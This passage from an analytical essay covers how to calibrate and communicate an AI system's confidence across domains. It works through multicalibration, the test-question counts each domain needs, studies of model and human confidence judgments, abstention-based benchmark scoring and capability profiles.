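All this depends on somebody being able to tell when the system is wrong. People don't need to be better than a system to check it. A proof checker can verify theorems it couldn't discover, and anyone can check a rain forecast by seeing whether it rained. Questions like the rent cap remain the hard cases. In a domain with no usable record, the system is like Ballantyne's classical pianist who claims to play bebop, except that nobody can test the claim. Correlations between benchmarks give some reason to expect the system to do well there, but they don't show how often it will be wrong, which a user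 needs to know when the stakes are high.

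## What calibration for each domain would require

An AI system could attach a confidence level, such as 80%, to each answer to show users how likely it is to be right. That number helps only if it is accurate in the question's domain. This requires a list of domains, marked test questions in each, a way to sort new questions into those domains, a signal that users notice, and new tests whenever the system changes.

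### Calibrated overall, wrong in every domain

A system is calibrated if, among the answers it gives with confidence p, a share p prove correct:

P(correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p

Per-domain calibration requires the same within each domain d:

P(correct | confidence = p, domain = d) = p, for every p and every d

A system can be calibrated overall without being calibrated in any domain. Suppose it gives every answer 80% confidence. Half its questions are about maths, where it is right 95% of the time, and half are about housing policy, where it is right 65% of the time. It is right 80% of the time overall, so it is perfectly calibrated on the full set, but it is 15 points underconfident in maths and 15 points overconfident in housing policy. A city official who requires at least 75% confidence would act on policy answers that are only 65% likely to be right, while one who requires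 90% would reject maths answers that are 95% likely to be right.

Even per-domain calibration is a fairly weak guarantee. A system that gave 95% confidence to every maths answer and 65% to every policy answer would be calibrated in both domains if it was right at those rates, but its confidence wouldn't help anyone tell its good policy answers from its bad ones. Gans's sighted user, who can see the likely error on each task, has much more information.

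Researchers therefore measure these two qualities separately. For expected calibration error, or ECE, they sort answers into groups by confidence and average the gap between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σ (share of answers in the group) × |average confidence − accuracy|

In the example, ECE is 0 overall and 0.15 in each domain. The other measure, AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

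### When domains overlap

A question about the statistics of a drug trial belongs to both medicine and statistics, so an AI's confidence in its answer should be calibrated for both fields. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) call this multicalibration in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*. A predictor is multicalibrated if it is calibrated, to within a tolerance α, on every set in a chosen list, and the sets can overlap freely.

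Their concern was discrimination. A lender could assign every member of a poor community the community's average estimated chance of repaying a loan. Those estimates would be calibrated for the community as a whole, but unfair to the members who would certainly repay. If the data can identify those members, adding them to the list as a separate set forces the lender to get their chances right too.

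The method starts with any predictor and repairs it step by step. It looks for a set, and a confidence v within that set, where v is too far from the share of cases that turn out positive (for an AI system, the share of correct answers). It replaces v with roughly the true share, then searches again, because the repair may have upset an overlapping set. The search has to end, because each repair lowers the average squared error of the predictions, which can't fall below zero. In the simplest version, a repair lowers it by:

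(share of all cases repaired) × (v − true share)²

Policy questions make up half of all cases, so lowering the confidence of those answers from 80% to 65% would reduce the average squared error by 0.5 × 0.15², or about 0.011. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that multicalibration can be achieved with almost no loss of accuracy.

It can cost a lot in data, though. Their upper limit on the number of cases needed grows in proportion to:

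log(number of sets) / (α^5.5 × γ^1.5)

Here γ is the share of all cases that falls in the smallest set. Increasing the number of sets from 42 to 14,000 multiplies the limit by only about 2.6, but shrinking the smallest set from 10% of cases to 0.1% multiplies it by 1,000. A list of 14,000 domains is bound to contain some tiny ones.

In *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) calibrated the confidence of Qwen3-8B, a small language model, by topic. Its computer security answers with 70% to 80% confidence then appeared well calibrated, with an average confidence of 76.1% and an accuracy of 74.7%. But when the model's written reasoning had considered several plausible options, only 50.0% of these answers were correct, compared with 90.6% of the rest. Average confidence was about 76% in both groups, so a user could not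 have used it to tell them apart.

They then added sets based on the reasoning, such as whether it expressed uncertainty or revised an earlier claim. This cut the squared error by a further 4.5–15.0% across four collections of questions. Sets based only on the reasoning also made the confidence much better calibrated across topics, even though the method never used the topics. Fedorova and colleagues suggest that the errors depend on how the model reasoned rather than what the question was about. The study tested only one small model on exam and trivia questions, but its results fit the other evidence that an AI system's limits follow skills more closely than fields.

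### Drawing up domains and testing them

Somebody has to choose the domains and decide how finely to divide them. A broad domain can hide large differences, as computer security did for Qwen3-8B, but dividing it into narrower domains requires test questions for each one.

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, divides six domains, including law, health and business, into 42 topics. Jackson, Keating and colleagues chose the domains partly because together they account for 44% of US wages. ESCO, the European Commission's catalogue of roughly 14,000 skills, is much more detailed, and Morris and colleagues mention it as a possible basis for profiles.

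The number of test questions each domain needs depends on how precise the answer has to be. To estimate an accuracy p to within a margin e, with the usual 95% confidence, a tester needs about:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / e²

For an accuracy of 90% and a margin of 3 points, that is 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0009, or about 384 questions.

In a high-stakes setting, a hospital might want to be 95% sure that a system's error rate is below 1%. The system would then have to answer about 300 questions in a row without a mistake, because a system with an error rate of exactly 1% would have only about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of doing that.

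| Number of domains | Questions to fix 90% accuracy to within 3 points | Faultless answers to show an error rate below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 384 | 300 |
| 6 (AA-Omniscience domains) | 2,304 | 1,800 |
| 42 (AA-Omniscience topics) | 16,128 | 12,600 |
| 14,000 (ESCO skills) | about 5.4 million | about 4.2 million |

These figures are on the low side because they cover only one accuracy figure per domain. Checking calibration at five levels of confidence would take several times as many questions. With 14,000 domains, about 700 of the 95% margins would also miss the true value by chance, and nobody would know which ones. Requiring a faultless score can also fail good systems. A system with a true error rate of 0.5%, well within the hospital's limit, would make at least one mistake in 300 questions 78% of the time.

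Even a large test can give imprecise results when divided by subject. AA-Omniscience has 6,000 questions, an average of 1,000 per domain, which gives a margin of error of about 3 percentage points for a model with 39% accuracy, the highest in the 2025 results. Each topic averages 143 questions, which raises the margin to about 8 points. Jackson and colleagues published only a tenth of the questions, to keep AI developers from training on the rest, and they warn that this public sample is too small for reliable results by domain.

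The test questions also have to resemble what users will ask. Suppose a system gets 98% of routine tax questions right and 82% of unusual ones. A test with equal numbers of each would put its accuracy at 90%, but an accountant who asked four unusual questions for every routine one would find it right only about 85% of the time. This illustrates Zhao's point that a claim about reliability should specify which users it covers.

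AI can do much of the work of writing millions of factual questions. For AA-Omniscience, GPT-5 wrote and filtered the questions from authoritative sources, and a Gemini model marked the answers. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that using GPT-5 to write the questions could favour related models. Tasks that need an expert's judgment are harder to scale. If marking one takes an hour, marking 384 would take a specialist nearly ten weeks of full-time work for a single domain.

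Some domains may not need separate calibration. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) describes a way of training models to give better confidence figures, and the method's advantage over rival methods transferred from maths to code and from code to maths. But a computer can check the answers in both domains, so this is a rather easy test of transfer. *I-CALM* (2026) covers a wider range of subjects. GPT-4o mini's calibration was similar in most of them but notably worse in law and engineering.

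A sensible compromise would be to give each domain a small test and save large tests for the exceptions. With 40 questions and an accuracy of 80%, the margin of error is about 12 points, which is small enough to detect a domain that is 30 points worse than expected.

### Sorting new questions

Once the domains have numbers, applying them to a new question requires assigning that question to a domain. Fedorova and colleagues use existing subject labels where available and otherwise group questions by their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts so that similar texts have similar lists.

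Even a few sorting mistakes can make the stated confidence badly wrong for the missorted questions. Suppose the system that is right on 95% of maths questions and 65% of policy questions uses a sorter that puts one question in ten in the wrong group. The "maths" group is then 90% maths and 10% policy, so the system is right on 92% of it. That figure is accurate for the group as a whole, but a policy question in the group also gets a confidence of 92%, when the system has only a 65% chance of getting it right.

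Hybridized questions belong to several domains at once. If an answer is right only when every part of it is right, and errors in the parts are independent, the reliabilities multiply. Suppose the official's question about a rent cap needs economics, housing law and facts about the city, and the system is 95%, 90% and 80% reliable on them:

0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.684

If the three parts fail independently, the full answer is wrong nearly a third of the time, even though each part's score is respectable. If they don't, the full answer could be correct anywhere from 65% of the time, if no two parts ever fail together, to 80%, if the other parts fail only when the city facts are wrong.

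Even that range assumes the system combines the parts correctly. In the BCG brand case, GPT-4 handled the spreadsheet correctly but missed how the interviews changed the meaning of the spreadsheet's numbers. The only way to measure how reliably a system combines the parts is to test it on whole hybridized questions. AA-Omniscience's 42 topics make 861 possible pairs, so testing each pair with 384 questions would take about 330,000 questions.

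### How good models' own confidence is

The cheapest signal is a confidence that the model states itself. Its quality varies a lot between models and between subjects.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models stated an average confidence of 88% across its question sets, and that their overconfidence varied by set. Reasoning models' stated confidence had a correlation of 0.94 with their chance of being right, compared with 0.48 for other models. This is better evidence that their confidence rises and falls with their accuracy than that the stated percentages are correct, because a model that was always 20 points too confident would have a correlation of 1.

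*Beyond Calibration* (2026) asked models for their confidence before and after they solved a problem. In logic, GPT-5.4 had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.483 beforehand, so its confidence was off by 48 points on average. Claude Sonnet 4.6's ECE in logic rose from 0.341 before solving to 0.472 afterwards, and its AUC fell from 0.767 to 0.695. Solving the problems seems to have made it more confident but no better at spotting its own mistakes. Calibration was better on trivia. Newer models have since replaced both, but the contrast between logic and trivia suggests that one correction may not work for every subject.

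*The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) covers 33 models on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. The models' stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones best in applied professional knowledge, and worst in formal reasoning and natural science. These are averages across the models, and the profiles of single models were too unreliable to interpret. The results are therefore of limited help to a user, who relies on a particular model. A strong model's profile is even harder to estimate, because a model that gets 95% of 200 questions right has only ten wrong answers to analyze.

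### Getting the signal to the user

People don't normally see a model's confidence, so they guess it from the model's prose. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much information about confidence is lost this way. They took each model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers, then showed people the model's answer and explanation and asked how likely the answer was to be right.

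| Model and questions | Model's AUC | People's AUC |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o, short answers | 0.781 | 0.592 |

The models distinguished right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but people reading their explanations did so only slightly better than chance. Longer explanations made readers more confident but no more accurate. The models are old and most of the readers weren't experts, so the exact numbers may not apply now, but fluent prose can still hide a doubtful answer.

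The models were told to open their explanations with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". In the cases where this wording matched the model's real confidence, people's estimates were better calibrated and separated right answers from wrong ones more accurately. This was a simulation using existing responses, so nobody used a system that worked this way. People's own answers to the questions didn't improve, because they rarely knew the right answer.

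Caveats like these can work if they vary with the model's real confidence. Morris and colleagues propose two other signals. A model could abstain from requests it handles badly and recommend another model. Developers could also include a profile of the model's strengths and weaknesses in the system card, the document they publish with a new model.

Abstention warns users when they need it, but when a system should abstain depends on the stakes. If a wrong answer does k times as much harm as a right one does good, the system should answer only when its chance of being right is above k/(k + 1). That is 50% when k is 1, and 90% when k is 9. A single threshold set by the developer will be wrong for most people, but users can set their own if the system gives them a calibrated probability that its answer is right.

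AA-Omniscience sets k at 1. Its index subtracts wrong answers from right ones and divides by the total number of questions:

index = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / (all questions)

Partly correct answers and abstentions add nothing to the numerator. In the 2025 results, GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy, at 39%, but gave a wrong answer to 81% of the questions it failed to get right, giving it an index of about −10. Claude 4.1 Opus was right less often (36%) but abstained more, and had the highest index, 4.8. A system that refused to answer anything would have scored 0 and come fourth out of 36, which shows that most models guessed badly and that the index can produce odd rankings.

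The choice of k still affects which model ranks first. On the newer questions in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54 and Claude Fable 5.1 has 46. Their published figures imply that Carbon gets about 59% right and 5% wrong, while Fable gets 68% right and 22% wrong. If a wrong answer lost only half a point, a change Jackson and colleagues suggest considering, the two would score about the same.

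Artificial Analysis also publishes a Decision Index that avoids choosing a threshold, for models that pick from a fixed set of options and give each a probability. A question scores:

50 × (1 + c − (p − c)²)

Here p is the probability the model gave its chosen answer, and c is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. The score equals the payoff from answering when p is above a threshold and passing the question on when it is below, averaged over every possible threshold. It is a neat way to grade abstention, but rather forgiving. The system that gave 80% to everything would average 82.0. If it switched to 95% for maths and 65% for policy, its average would rise only to 83.1. A developer trying to climb the leaderboard would have little reason to fix a 15-point confidence error in every domain.

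Profiles on system cards are the weakest of these signals for everyday use. Users would have to find the card, work out which line applied to their question, and remember it while reading a persuasive answer. Morris and colleagues accept that profiles might confuse people. Their profiles compare models with humans, but a card would need to give the share of correct answers, the margin of error and the model version tested instead. Such a card would help a hospital or city government choose a system, and help software send each question to the most suitable model.

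### Renewing the numbers

All of these numbers describe one version of one system. The best score on AA-Omniscience's original questions was 4.8 in November 2025. Less than a year later, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard listed GPT-6 Astra at 44, so a card from 2025 would have been badly out of date.

Re-testing takes much less work than the original test because the questions and answer key already exist. Using the same questions also makes changes in accuracy easier to detect. If each version were tested on a fresh sample of 384 questions, the margin of error on the difference between two accuracies near 90% would be about 4 points, so a fall from 90% to 87% could easily be due to chance.

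But the questions also become outdated. Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced part of the set that October, removing questions that had become too easy or were already public and correcting ambiguous or faulty ones. Scores on the old and new sets aren't comparable, so anyone tracking a model's reliability over time has to start again or run both sets.

### Predicting success from abilities

Testing every domain might be unnecessary if testers could work out what a task demands and whether a system has the abilities to meet it. In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) compare this to the high jump. If you know an athlete can clear two metres, you can predict what will happen at three. You couldn't predict that from knowing only that they cleared 85% of their jumps.

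They used 19,535 questions from existing benchmarks. Following an earlier method called ADeLe, two AI models rated how much each question demanded of abilities such as memory, planning and social understanding, on a scale from 0 to 5. The researchers merged these into eight abilities and estimated six AI systems' level on each, from the questions they got right and wrong. In the statistical model, a system's margin on an ability is its level minus the question's demand, and its chance of success is:

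1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The value z combines the margins, giving extra weight to the worst. Suppose a system has margins of 3, 3 and −2 on the three abilities a task needs. If z were their average, the chance of success would be 79%. With the weighting that Prunty and colleagues use, leaving out a constant, the chance is 29%. The extra weight suits jagged systems, because excellent recall of facts can't make up for not knowing where objects are when a plan depends on it.

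All six systems had profiles of a similar shape. They were strongest on factual knowledge, language and social understanding, and weakest on planning, reasoning about actions and keeping track of objects. These differences are between skills, and eight numbers are much easier to keep up to date than 14,000.

The method isn't ready to replace testing, though. To connect abilities to jobs, Prunty and colleagues asked 410 employees which abilities mattered most for their work. The answers show how important each ability is, but not how much of it a task demands. Balance is important for both waiting tables and walking a tightrope, but the tightrope requires far more of it. The researchers say their scores only compare systems and don't give a probability of success. The comparison also didn't distinguish much between work activities, since Gemini 3.1 Pro came first on all 18.

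The proposed method would rate the demands of real tasks on the same 0-to-5 scale. This could produce probabilities of success, but someone would have to check them against real results. So far, the method has recovered the abilities of simulated systems that follow its own assumptions, which is a necessary but easy test. No question in the collection reached level 5 on any of the merged abilities, so predictions for the hardest work would be guesses. People and machines may also use different abilities for the same task, so a rating based on what the task demands of a person could mislead.

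### Domains with no answer key

Every method so far needs somebody to mark answers right or wrong, so test makers prefer questions that are easy to mark. AA-Omniscience uses only questions with a single correct answer, and Prunty and colleagues dropped some collections because a computer couldn't score them. A high score in law on AA-Omniscience means a model can recall facts such as which Privy Council case in 2020 dealt with remoteness of damage. It doesn't show whether the model gives good legal advice, but a user who saw "law: 90%" on a system card could easily think the model does.

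Long-range policy questions may have answers, but they arrive too late to use for calibration. If a system forecasts the effect of a rent cap over 20 years, nobody can score the forecast until long after the system has been replaced. Even then, nobody will know what rents would have been without the cap. Testers can check the system's one-year forecasts, but accuracy on those is weak evidence of accuracy over 20 years.

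Ethics is harder still, because people disagree about what the correct answers are, and some philosophers doubt that there are any. Marking a model's answers against a panel of ethicists would measure how well it predicts the panel's opinions. A model that gives 70% confidence to the kinds of moral claims that 70% of the panel accept would be calibrated to those opinions, even if the whole panel were wrong.

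Some partial checks don't need an answer key. Contradictory answers can't both be right, so if a system reverses its verdict on 20% of questions when a tester rewords them, at least 10% of its answers are wrong. Artificial Analysis includes a similar test in its Decision Index. It checks whether a model's choice stays the same when the order of the options or the wording changes. Such tests can prove that a system is unreliable but not that it is reliable, since a system could be perfectly consistent and always wrong.

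Testers can also grade a system's answers to the factual parts of a question. If sound advice on rents requires the right economics, the right law and the right facts about the city, the advice can't be more reliable than the weakest of the three. These grades set an upper limit on the system's reliability but not a lower one, because it could get every fact right and still weigh the interests of tenants and landlords badly. To be accurate, a system card would have to list that weighing as "not measured".
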